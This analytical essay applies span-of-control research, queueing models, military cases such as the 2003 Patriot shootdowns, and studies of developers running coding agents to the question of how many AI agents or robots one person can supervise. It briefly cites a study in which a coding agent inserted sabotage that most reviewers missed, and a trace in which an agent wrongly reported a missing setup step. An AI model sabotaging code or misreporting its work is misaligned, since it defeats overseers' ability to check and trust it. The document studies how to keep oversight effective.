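With these invented figures, an organization that pays for all the damage would choose a span of 20, and one that pays for only half, perhaps because some victims can't bring a claim, would choose 40. Armies may respond less to such costs than businesses do, since the money comes from the treasury and the commander who chose the span may have moved on before anyone pays. Blycha and colleagues also warn that strict liability (liability without proof of fault) could discourage people from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

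### Writing the limits in advance

Blycha and colleagues propose building legal limits into the systems that agents use, explicitly so that one person can answer for many more agents. The responsible person approves a set of rules before the agents start. Separate software then checks each proposed act against the rules and can allow it, block it or refer it to that person. Blycha and colleagues compare approving the rules to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares, since a later trade within those settings can still fairly be attributed to the investor.

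The rules could limit a weapon to a set area, period and types of target. Its authority to attack would lapse outside those limits, even if it had lost contact with its commander. For some attacks, the software could require approval from both a commander and a legal officer, which would restore a little of the sharing of responsibility that a human chain of command provides.

Rules written in advance will miss some cases. A rule that permits attacks on military trucks in one valley for one hour may not account for a truck that has started carrying wounded soldiers, whom the laws of war protect. The proposal includes a second check, in which a language model judges acts against broader written standards, but that model can make mistakes too. Blycha and colleagues designed the system and have not yet run the simulations they plan, so there is no evidence of how many agents one person could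 responsibly direct with it.

The design contains something close to a span limit, and like Hamilton's limit for human subordinates, it is based on counting referrals. It caps how many questions a group of agents may refer to the responsible person. If the group exceeds the cap, the software narrows the agents' authority or stops them from making new copies. With a cap of 12 questions an hour, one person could direct 24 agents that each refer a question every two hours. If better rules cut this to one question every ten hours, the same person could direct 120 agents.

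## The supervisor's attention

Besides answering questions, a supervisor has to give subordinates orders and check their work, even if they never ask for anything. If each subordinate needs about the same amount of time, the largest possible span is the supervisor's available time divided by the time each one needs.

Suppose an officer spends all their time leading a team of analysts, and each analyst needs 12 minutes of it an hour: four for directing, four for checking, three for coaching and one for welfare. The officer can lead five analysts. AI agents that need no coaching or welfare take eight minutes each, so the officer can lead seven. But if the agents also work twice as fast, they need twice as many orders and produce twice as much to check. Each then takes 16 minutes, and the span falls to three.

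| Subordinates | Directing | Checking | Coaching and welfare | Total minutes each | Span | Work done per hour, in analyst-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Agents at human speed | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Agents at twice that speed | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 6 |

The officer with three fast agents gets more done than the officer with five analysts, despite the narrower span. At either speed, the officer spends eight minutes directing and checking what an analyst would do in an hour, so they can handle at most seven and a half analyst-hours of work per hour. The officer can raise that limit only by spending less time on each piece of work, not by using faster agents.

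The supervisor's limited attention therefore passes the substitution test as a reason for a limit, although the number changes. The supervisor no longer has to spend attention on coaching and welfare, which the analysts needed, but still has to direct and check the work because the mission requires it.

### Counting relationships and counting items

Graicunas calculated that adding a sixth subordinate raises the number of relationships from 100 to 222, a 122% increase for 20% more subordinates. An officer who tried to attend to all 222 in an hour would have about 16 seconds for each.

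Few of the relationships Graicunas counted need the supervisor's attention. With six subordinates, only six of the relationships are between the supervisor and one person alone, and 30 are between pairs of subordinates. In the other 186, the supervisor deals with one subordinate while some set of the others is present, and most of those gatherings never happen. Graicunas also gave a lower count for independent work, which Nickols reproduces, of 41 relationships for five subordinates and 78 for six. This count still nearly doubles with the sixth subordinate because it includes every possible group.

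A supervisor may need to watch only a few of the possible relationships between tasks. In a recent experiment with coding agents, Long, Shi and colleagues (*ParallelPilot*, 2026) gave developers software projects with six tickets each (a ticket is a written request for one piece of work). Two tickets required changes to the same file, another two depended on each other, and the last two were independent. Only two of the 15 possible pairs needed coordination. The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't show what is typical.

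Finding those two pairs still takes work, and missing one can waste a lot of time. Before the experiment, 14 of the 16 participants said they had seen agents make overlapping or conflicting edits. A developer in an earlier round of interviews had found that reconciling such edits took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

Another popular argument relies on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 speculation that people can process seven items at once, plus or minus two. According to Ford and colleagues, some researchers likened this limit to the number of subordinates a commander can control. In research on small groups, groups of five had also rated highest in cohesion. Management consultants guessed that this reflected a similar mental limit and recommended at most five subordinates.

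Ford and colleagues think this "rule of five" relies on outdated ideas about how people process information. Research from the late 1970s found that people can get around such limits when procedures are standard, tasks are similar and the organization makes communication clear. The analogy is also weak because a commander doesn't have to hold every subordinate in mind at once, and can keep six of them on a list while talking to the seventh. Miller's limit of seven would be more relevant if all seven subordinates needed a decision at the same time.

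### From eleven Marines to three team leaders

The Marine Corps based its own limit on combat experience. Webb (1972), in *Flexibility and the Fire Team*, describes a Second World War rifle squad of 12 with no subgroups, whose leader found it immensely difficult to control as many as 11 others. The Corps's manual, however, gives the early squad only nine members. In 1944 the Corps settled on squads with three fire teams, so the squad leader gave orders to three team leaders. A squad leader with one minute between rushes across open ground could give about five seconds to each of 11 Marines, or 20 seconds to each of three team leaders.

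Besides reducing the demands on the squad leader's attention, the Corps wanted small units that could move on their own, each built around a Browning Automatic Rifle. Before the change, a squad leader who needed a flanking party had to pick individual men on the spot. The history is good evidence that 11 direct subordinates were too many under fire, but it can't show whether three was better than five.

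Webb, who had led a platoon in Vietnam, argued that a fire team leader with at most three subordinates didn't have enough to do. He cited a military textbook that put the useful range at three to seven subordinates, and proposed teams of six, in which each leader would direct five others. Small teams also shrank quickly. In one of his first fights, Webb ordered his squads to rush forward by fire teams and was amazed to find that one squad's first team was a single Marine.

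If agents replaced the 11 Marines, the squad leader would still have only a minute. But software can send one order to several agents at once, so the leader might be able to group them without finding a capable corporal for each group. Researchers have tried this with robots, after working out how many one person can control individually.

### Fan-out and the cost of waiting

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore the robot to peak performance.

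Suppose a robot needs four minutes of attention and can then work alone for 20. During those 20 minutes, the operator can spend four minutes on each of five other robots before returning to the first. The operator can therefore run six robots, which gives the formula for fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

This formula is another way to express the time budget. Each robot takes four of every 24 minutes, or a sixth of the operator's time. The formula assumes that the robots are alike and work independently, and that the operator is always ready when one needs help.

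Fan-out depends on the task and the commander's standards as well as the robot. Raising the threshold for acceptable performance shortens neglect time, so a commander who demands better work can run fewer robots. According to Crandall and colleagues, robots can also be neglected for less time in cluttered surroundings with many possible routes. When an operator turns back to a robot, its performance may keep falling while the operator works out what it has been doing.

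Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for help:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robot in the example waits six minutes before the operator gets to it, the estimate drops from six robots to three. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs anything.

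To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. Each person used one of four displays, ranging from a table of text to a system that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

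Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem and 35 seconds when the operator was busy. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones per person by between 36% and 67%. The 36% drop occurred with the most automated display, which shows that operators can lose track of drones that need little from them.

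To help its users, one display pointed out upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but they became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. This result deserves caution because only three people used each display, and everyone had four drones. Cummings and Mitchell calculated the effect for larger numbers of drones but didn't test it.

They also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed much worse. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggest that operators may perform better when they work below maximum capacity. The officer in the earlier example was busy for all 60 minutes. Limiting the officer to 70%, or 42 minutes, would cut the span from five to three for human analysts, from seven to five for agents at human speed, and from three to two for fast agents.

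### One person with many robots

Experiments have produced very different limits. In simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one operator could control from one to 12 aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles. Olsen and Wood developed the measure further in *Fan-out*, and their tests with simulated search robots showed little benefit beyond about eight robots. They thought the plateau depended heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports their result and also found tasks with no plateau.

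Making a robot more capable doesn't always raise fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at once, by much. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) compared a robot that could plan with one that couldn't. Planning left participants more attention for a second task, but it raised fan-out only from 1.66 to 2.30, or from one whole robot to two.

Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise can be much larger when the robots seldom need help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to step in while a single robot practiced handling objects. In the test-tube task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help. Ten such robots would take up an average of 30.8% of one operator's time, and ten robots doing the easiest task, which used a disk, would take up 8.5%. At those rates, about 32 robots handling test tubes or 117 handling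 disks would take up all of one person's time. But nobody ran ten robots together, and the paper warns that averages don't limit how many robots may need help at once.

The largest trial with real vehicles was part of OFFSET, a robot-swarm program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At the program's final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two commanders took shifts directing a swarm of about 100 small drones and ground robots around a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

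The researchers continuously estimated workload by combining measurements of thinking, speech, hearing and physical effort with a model of visual effort. They classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about two minutes per hour if the estimates were evenly spaced. The commanders crossed the threshold frequently but still completed their missions. According to ZME Science, overload often came when they had to devise new tactics or reassign tasks, and the number of robots mattered less.

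The commanders chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, instead of giving 100 separate orders. Software then picked nearby robots with suitable cameras. Drones with low batteries could swap places with others automatically. In an Oregon State University account, Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback choosing a play. One published image of the commander's display shows six groups starting a mission, which would fit the Marine Corps's rule of three to seven.

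*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains why this helps. When an operator commands each robot separately, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. When one command goes to many robots, the operator spends less time on each. An order that takes four minutes to give to 20 robots takes 12 seconds per robot, as long as they can all do the same job and don't each send back a question that needs a different answer.

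OFFSET is therefore good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots in groups, but poor evidence that anyone can understand 100 separate tasks. The conditions were also easier than in war. The commanders were trained on the system, had mission plans prepared in advance, and wore virtual-reality headsets in a safe place. The enemies were printed tags, some with radio beacons. A commander under fire would have less attention to give the same software.

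### People who run several AI agents

Software developers now do much the same with AI agents, and many seem to settle on about three. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at their own organization. Eight usually ran three coding agents at once, and most ran between two and four. Their individual maximums were usually between three and eight, though one described giving small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. These numbers resemble military spans, but they come from a few people using particular tools, and nobody tested whether a fourth or fifth agent would have made their work worse.

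In the experiment that followed, 16 developers worked on one project with their usual kind of tools and another with a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. They had 20 minutes for each.

| Result | Usual tools | With dashboard | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Measured |
| Participants who finished all six tickets | 8 | 14 | Measured |
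| Most agents in use at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 | Measured |
| Agents participants felt comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 | Opinion |
| Feeling of efficiency, from 1 to 7 | 3.75 | 5.44 | Opinion |

The dashboard helped people keep several agents busy. The experiment shows that better tools can reduce the time supervisors spend finding out which agent is waiting. But participants reported no significant improvement in their control over the agents or their success in redirecting them. The researchers also left code review out of the task. Since checking takes up much of a supervisor's time, the experiment can't show that someone can responsibly supervise four agents.

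Much of the remaining work seems to be review. Park and colleagues sorted 1,114 quotations about supervising agents from developers' discussions on Reddit. Of these, 366 were about reviewing finished work, compared with 204 about planning and 73 about watching agents while they ran. These counts suggest that a span based only on how many agents someone can watch will be too wide. They don't show how developers divide their time, since people may write more about whatever annoys them.

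Nobody can read everything that even one agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents, while an average adult reads about five. Three agents writing continuously would produce roughly 20 to 26 times what their supervisor could read. Developers cope by skimming or asking for summaries. One interviewed developer read the agents' notes instead of the code. This saves a lot of time, but the supervisor then depends on the agent's account of its own work.

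Much of the writing on this subject consists of arguments, with few measurements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that watching agents in real time often demands more than users can manage, which fits the reading speeds but doesn't establish how many agents one person can supervise. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. None of these studies counted the mistakes that the same people missed when supervising three, six and 12 agents, which would settle the span for a given task.

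### Tireless agents and tired supervisors

Agents can keep producing work for their supervisor to check overnight, when human analysts would have stopped. Suppose the officer directs seven agents that work at human speed for eight hours and leaves them running for the other 16. Each hour of an agent's work needs four minutes of checking, so the officer returns to 448 minutes of checking (7 × 16 × 4), almost a full shift, before looking at any of that day's work.

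More supervisors could share the work. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or sickness. The span at any moment is still seven, but the army employs one supervisor for fewer than two agents. Keeping five human analysts on duty around the clock would take the same 4.2 supervisors and 21 analysts, a ratio of one to five. Using agents removes the need for the 21 analysts, but supervisors need sleep, so their post still takes 4.2 people.

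The officer could also stop most agents overnight, or give them only work that is quick to check, such as searching for one type of vehicle. Either choice reduces the advantage of having subordinates that don't tire.

Agents can also take up a supervisor's short breaks. Long and colleagues found that developers usually started extra agents to fill the time they would have spent waiting for the first. One developer recalled relaxing while programs compiled, but with five or six agents running, was almost always answering a question or redirecting one of them. This may be a good use of working time, but it removes pauses in which a person could recover or think about the whole job.

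There is little direct evidence on fatigue. In the survey before the dashboard experiment, 14 of 16 developers said that switching between agents was mentally taxing. One of the developers interviewed earlier said that juggling different features soon left the brain "fried". Another, who was directing three sessions, called the work "a little more tiring" and sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in one session. These reports come from a few people at one company, and 20-minute tests can't show what happens after ten hours.

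Adams and colleagues went further by asking the swarm commanders about stress and fatigue every ten minutes, but only two people served as commanders. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that researchers still have to establish, among other things, how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

Until they do, it would be sensible to base the span on how many agents an officer can supervise at the end of a shift. If the officer needs four minutes to check an hour of an agent's work when fresh and six when tired, the total time each agent requires rises from eight minutes an hour to ten. An officer who could supervise seven agents in the morning could then supervise only six.

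### Whether better agents need less checking

Agents that make fewer mistakes should need less checking, so an officer could supervise more of them. If checking fell from four minutes to one, an agent working at human speed would take five minutes of the officer's hour, and the span would rise from seven to 12. With no checking, the span would be 15, because the officer would still spend four minutes directing each agent.

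Better instructions can help too. In the discussions that Park and colleagues analyzed, developers reported that careful planning reduced later corrections. One said that an agent could finish a job in a single pass if the design and test plan were good enough. These are opinions, not measurements. Supervisors also spend some of the time they save on planning and instructing, so the span grows by less than the drop in checking suggests.

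But a supervisor can't easily tell how much checking is still necessary, because many faults are easy to miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 participants check work by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success in finding defects varied substantially between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. A supervisor who feels able to handle more agents may therefore be wrong, and the finding that four felt comfortable in the dashboard experiment is weak evidence that four is a safe span.

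Deliberate faults can be even harder to catch. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason was that people had barely reviewed the code.

Reliability can make this worse. Richard and colleagues review research showing that operators pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable, and are less prepared when it fails. In one of their invented military scenarios, software keeps reassigning tasks as units' condition changes. The software's rate of output, not the number of officers available, determines how much each officer has to watch. If the officers approve almost everything, the software is in effect making the decisions.

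Total errors can also rise when the error rate falls. Suppose seven agents each finish six tasks an hour and get 5% of them wrong. The officer has about two mistakes to find among 42 tasks. If a better model gets only 2% wrong and the officer responds by running 28 agents, the officer has more than three mistakes to find among 168 tasks. Even if the officer spends the whole hour checking, each task gets about 21 seconds instead of 86.

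The officer can safely skip more checks when a mistake would do less harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to do serious harm. An officer might check one in 20 summaries of old reports but every set of coordinates that could lead to an attack. The span could therefore be wide for the first job and narrow for the second, even with the same agents.

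The proposal would also cap each person's review load. Above the cap, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. To test whether reviewers are checking the work, supervisors would plant known mistakes in it and count how many the reviewers catch. An army could use the same method to set an officer's span of control. It could start the officer with five agents, plant 20 mistakes each shift, and add agents only while the officer kept finding nearly all of the mistakes, including those planted in the last hour.

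## Decision time under danger

An officer who can check the work of seven agents in an ordinary hour may be unable to answer three of them in a minute of danger. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an email in which Major General Michael Vane, whose missile crews had shot down two friendly aircraft, described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." That minute is 0.07% of the day, so the crew's average workload is almost useless for judging how much it can handle in that minute.

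The same problem affects anyone whose subordinates face a common danger. Suppose five subordinates each need one 30-second decision an hour. Together, these decisions take two and a half minutes, or about 4% of the supervisor's time. If a shell lands among them and they all ask at once, the last one waits two and a half minutes for an answer. If nobody can safely wait more than two minutes, the supervisor can handle only four subordinates.

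This helps explain the U.S. Army's view that a commander can closely supervise fewer subordinates when the situation changes faster. The Army doesn't say how many fewer, but a simple model of a waiting line gives a rough idea.

### A queue for decisions

Suppose each subordinate asks for a decision every five minutes on average, at random moments, and each decision takes 30 seconds on average. The supervisor can make two decisions a minute (the service rate), while each subordinate adds 0.2 requests a minute to the arrival rate. The chance that an answer comes after the deadline, counting both the wait and the decision itself, is:

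chance of a late answer = exp(−(service rate − arrival rate) × deadline)

Here exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. With five subordinates and a two-minute deadline, the chance is exp(−(2 − 1) × 2), or about 14%.

| Subordinates | Time the supervisor is busy | Average time to an answer | Answers later than two minutes | Answers later than one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33 seconds | 3% | 17% |
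| 3 | 30% | 43 seconds | 6% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 minute | 14% | 37% |
| 8 | 80% | 2.5 minutes | 45% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually | Nearly all, eventually |

A supervisor with five subordinates has nothing to decide half the time, yet one answer in seven takes more than two minutes. Adding three more subordinates would raise that share to nearly half, even though the supervisor's idle time might seem to leave room for them.

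The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most decisions are short but a few are much longer, and that one supervisor answers requests in order. It also assumes that subordinates never abandon a request and keep raising new ones while they wait. If ten subordinates each stopped work until they got an answer, no more than ten requests could be waiting, so the queue couldn't grow forever. An agent that works on several tasks at once can keep submitting requests while earlier ones wait.

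The formula's most doubtful assumption is that problems arise independently. Several subordinates may face the same shell, and subordinates can also have runs of trouble. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 recorded sessions of coding agents. In one, an agent looked for a file in the wrong place and later reported, wrongly, that a setup step was missing. A statistical model predicted new sessions better when it assumed that each error temporarily raised the expected rate of further errors than when it ignored past errors. The same was true of 950 runs of other multi-step tasks, in which agents failed at 270 of 9,017 decisions. The analyses are exploratory and concern errors within one agent's work, but they suggest that a supervisor who has just dealt with one problem should expect another soon. Clustered problems produce more long waits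 than the formula predicts for the same average rate of problems.

Copies of an agent may also all stop to ask the same question. Software could merge forty identical questions into one and send the answer to every copy. This works for a question such as whether a bridge is still standing, but not when forty drones each need a different landing place.

The supervisor can also answer urgent requests first. With eight subordinates and one request in five urgent, a supervisor who drops routine decisions to deal with urgent ones can keep the share of urgent answers that take more than two minutes below 4%, instead of 45%. But someone has to label the requests correctly, and in a real emergency most of them may be urgent.

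A second supervisor also reduces late answers. If each supervisor takes four of the eight subordinates, 9% of answers are late. Sharing a single queue lowers this to 3%, because neither supervisor sits idle while the other has requests waiting. But both supervisors then have to understand what all eight subordinates are doing.

These calculations don't depend on whether the subordinates get tired or frightened. Replacing people with agents may change how often subordinates make requests, but the same number of requests produces the same delays. Decision time therefore passes the substitution test as a reason for a limit.

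### What stress does to the supervisor

The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the supervisor's decisions or for any change in their speed under stress. In an experiment published in 1971, Weltman, Smith and Egstrom put volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe they were on a simulated dive, although the pressure never changed. The volunteers did about as well as a control group on the task in front of them, but noticed fewer lights at the edge of their vision. A frightened supervisor might likewise deal well with the subordinate who is talking and miss an alert from another.

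Giora Keinan (1987) had students solve multiple-choice problems under threat of electric shock. They tended to answer before considering all the options, and went through them less systematically than students who faced no threat. The threats were mild and the students had no military training, so the results don't show how much worse an experienced officer decides under shellfire. Gary Klein's interviews with fire commanders suggest that experience helps. Most commanders recognized a familiar kind of situation and acted on the first workable plan, without comparing several. This is fast, but it can lead to serious mistakes when the situation only looks familiar.

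Stress could lengthen the queue or shorten it. If five subordinates need decisions and the supervisor's average decision time rises from 30 seconds to 45, the share of answers that take more than two minutes rises from 14% to 51%. If the supervisor rushes and averages 20 seconds, the share falls below 2%, but more of the answers may be wrong. An army that measured only response times would not detect those errors.

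The U.S. Army tries to protect decisions from stress by making as many of them routine as possible. In its doctrine, it accepts that tired or stressed soldiers make worse decisions, but holds that standing procedures let them carry on with many tasks anyway. For example, if a procedure covers what to do when a radio fails, the commander doesn't have to decide. The Army also warns against applying procedures blindly in situations they don't fit.

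### When no span is narrow enough

Shortening the deadline quickly reduces the number of people or agents one supervisor can serve. With the same rates as before, the largest spans that keep late answers to 10% or less are:

| Deadline | Largest span |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7 |
| 3 minutes | 6 |
| 2 minutes | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 2 |
| 1 minute | None |

With a one-minute deadline, even a supervisor with a single subordinate answers late about 17% of the time. About 14% of decisions take more than a minute by themselves, so eliminating the queue would barely help. In this example, no span meets the 10% standard if the deadline is shorter than about 77 seconds.

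An army then has to remove the decision from the supervisor's queue. It can delegate the decision to the subordinate on the spot, or prevent the question from arising, for instance by giving friendly aircraft a corridor in which no missile battery may fire. The supervisor can also decide in advance what a subordinate should do in a given situation.

If the supervisor keeps the decision anyway, someone must choose what the system does when the supervisor doesn't answer in time. Waiting is the obvious choice for an agent that summarizes reports, but in missile defense both waiting and acting can kill people.

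### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defense system can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorize each shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, explains that Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, which was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to confuse a missile with a friendly aircraft.

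On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its identification equipment had lost power without warning the crew.

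The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

A narrower span would not have helped, because the crew had to judge only one approaching object. They needed more time or better information. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through another battery's radio relay. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

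After this, commanders wanted a second check before each shot but also the speed of automatic mode. They left the batteries in automatic and put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare for a possible shot. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The officer had given several batteries a single short order, which saves time when the order is right but spreads a misunderstanding to all of them at once.

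The Air Force responded by requiring its specific approval for every Patriot shot. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too soon for anyone to request approval, and writes that the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the software misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. In an attack by 900 missiles, four false alarms would be fewer than one in 200. An automatic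 response that would be reckless during the smaller attack could therefore be sensible during the larger one, even with identical software.

The board likewise thought a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing also recommended running the systems manually.

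Hawley supports more oversight but doubts that people can provide it reliably without much better training. Operators who rarely need to intervene find it hard to stay alert, and when they do have to intervene, they need time to work out what is happening. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. By 2017 the Army had taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but in tests they still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly in situations they had never practiced.

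### One operator with several drones

Ukraine is short of soldiers, which gives it a strong reason to widen spans. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian drone unit Lasar's Group put one pilot in charge of a raid by five bombers. The one-to-five ratio shows how an army assigned its people, but not how well the pilot could have handled two drones in trouble at once. That depends on how often the drones needed a decision, how long they could wait for one, and what they did in the meantime.

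The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes in more detail how one operator can run a group of cargo drones, but doesn't give the number of drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, so jamming doesn't throw them off course. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes.

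Launching drones one at a time could keep their requests from arriving together. Suppose the final approach takes three minutes of manual flying. If the drones arrive four minutes apart, the operator can bring in many of them without handling two at once. If wind or enemy action bunches three together, the last has to wait six minutes while its battery drains. The operator can therefore safely control that many drones only while they arrive on schedule, and an enemy has reason to disrupt the schedule.

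The ministry reports that one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month thanks to the system. This is good evidence that the system is useful at the front, but weaker evidence about supervision, since deliveries could double even if the operator missed some problems. The DARPA swarm trial, which measured two commanders' workload as they directed about 100 robots, is more informative about supervision, though the commanders were not under fire.

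An attack described as a swarm may not show how many drones one person can supervise. Fink and Westlake's *NATO Drones* (2026) says that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that NATO should quickly follow. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war, and notes that people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. A hundred drones that each follow a route set before launch may overwhelm a defender, but nobody has to supervise them in flight.

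### Agent Network and the time it saves

The Pentagon is also using agents to speed up decisions about targets. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon unveiled a program called Agent Network on June 25, 2026. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds." The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

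That describes who has authority but gives little information about how well anyone can use it. The announcement includes a promise of rigorous testing, but no results or figures for how many agents or options one commander will handle. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

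Faster agents could give a commander more time to think. Suppose an enemy launcher will move in 20 minutes and analysts need 15 to find it and prepare options. The commander then has five minutes to decide. If agents do this work in seconds, the commander has nearly 20 minutes, enough to ask for another image or consult a lawyer.

But a headquarters could use the saved time to attack more targets. If each decision needs five minutes, one commander can make 12 an hour. Analysts who produce eight sets of options an hour leave the commander some time to spare. If agents produce 30, the commander has only two minutes for each, and still decides every case but in less than half the time needed. A limit on how many options the agents may present each hour would protect that time better than a limit on the number of agents, since one fast agent could present too many by itself.

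### When approval becomes a formality

Richard and colleagues warn that human approval can become a formality. As software takes over more of the work, officers have less time to step in before a mistake does harm, and they have the least time when operations move fastest. Agents that pass tasks to other agents shorten this time further. In research on people who supervise remote or multiple vehicles, the time available is one of the best predictors of whether they take over successfully, and it often matters more than experience.

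Automation that leaves people less prepared for a failure also tends to lighten their routine workload, so an officer may feel comfortable with a wide span until it becomes too wide. Explanations from the software don't reliably solve this problem. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely on a system too much, especially when the explanations were hard to follow or simply made the system's answer sound more plausible.

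An officer who approves recommendations without examining them can keep up with far more agents, but only because the officer is no longer deciding anything. If each approval takes three seconds on average and fifty agents each ask every five minutes, the formula predicts that only about one request in 22,000 will wait more than a minute for an answer.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that officers are approving recommendations carelessly. If agents are right 98% of the time, a careful officer will approve 196 of 200 recommendations and a careless one will approve all 200. Four rejections are easy to miss in the totals, so Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how often officers reject recommendations and recording why. An army could also compare how long officers spend on easy and hard cases, since an officer who spends three seconds on each is probably not reading them.

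Richard and colleagues don't test any of this, and they leave how to measure good supervision for later work. Their argument is still a good reason to distrust a promise that a human will approve every action, unless the promise also covers how much time that person will have.

### Approving each action or setting limits

People who want a human decision on each action can point to both Patriot shootdowns. The software applied its rules to a situation its designers hadn't foreseen, and a person with enough time and information might have noticed. A human can ask why an enemy missile would appear where friendly aircraft were due to land, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. Individual approval also prevents one bad rule from automatically causing many bad attacks.

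The argument depends on the person having time to think. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision themselves, and it was wrong. Hawley thinks that when many missiles come at once, operators who insist on close control could be overwhelmed, and a high level of automation is clearly necessary.

People can instead set limits in advance and let subordinates act within them, as armies have long done with human subordinates. The U.S. Army traces its practice to the German *Auftragstaktik*, in which a commander gives a subordinate a goal, resources and a time frame, and lets them choose the method. It also quotes its 1905 field regulations, which told officers to avoid detailed instructions when the situation might change before an order arrived. Fast missiles now create much the same problem, because a superior's answer would come too late.

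But the commander in 1905 relied on a subordinate's judgment for whatever the order left out. An agent may lack that judgment, so its limits need to be tighter and more explicit. Limits set in advance can still be wrong, as they were in the Tornado case, even though people had written Patriot's classification rules calmly, well before the war. The rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the UK Ministry of Defence reports that the inquiry wanted much narrower ones based on what Iraq was known to have.

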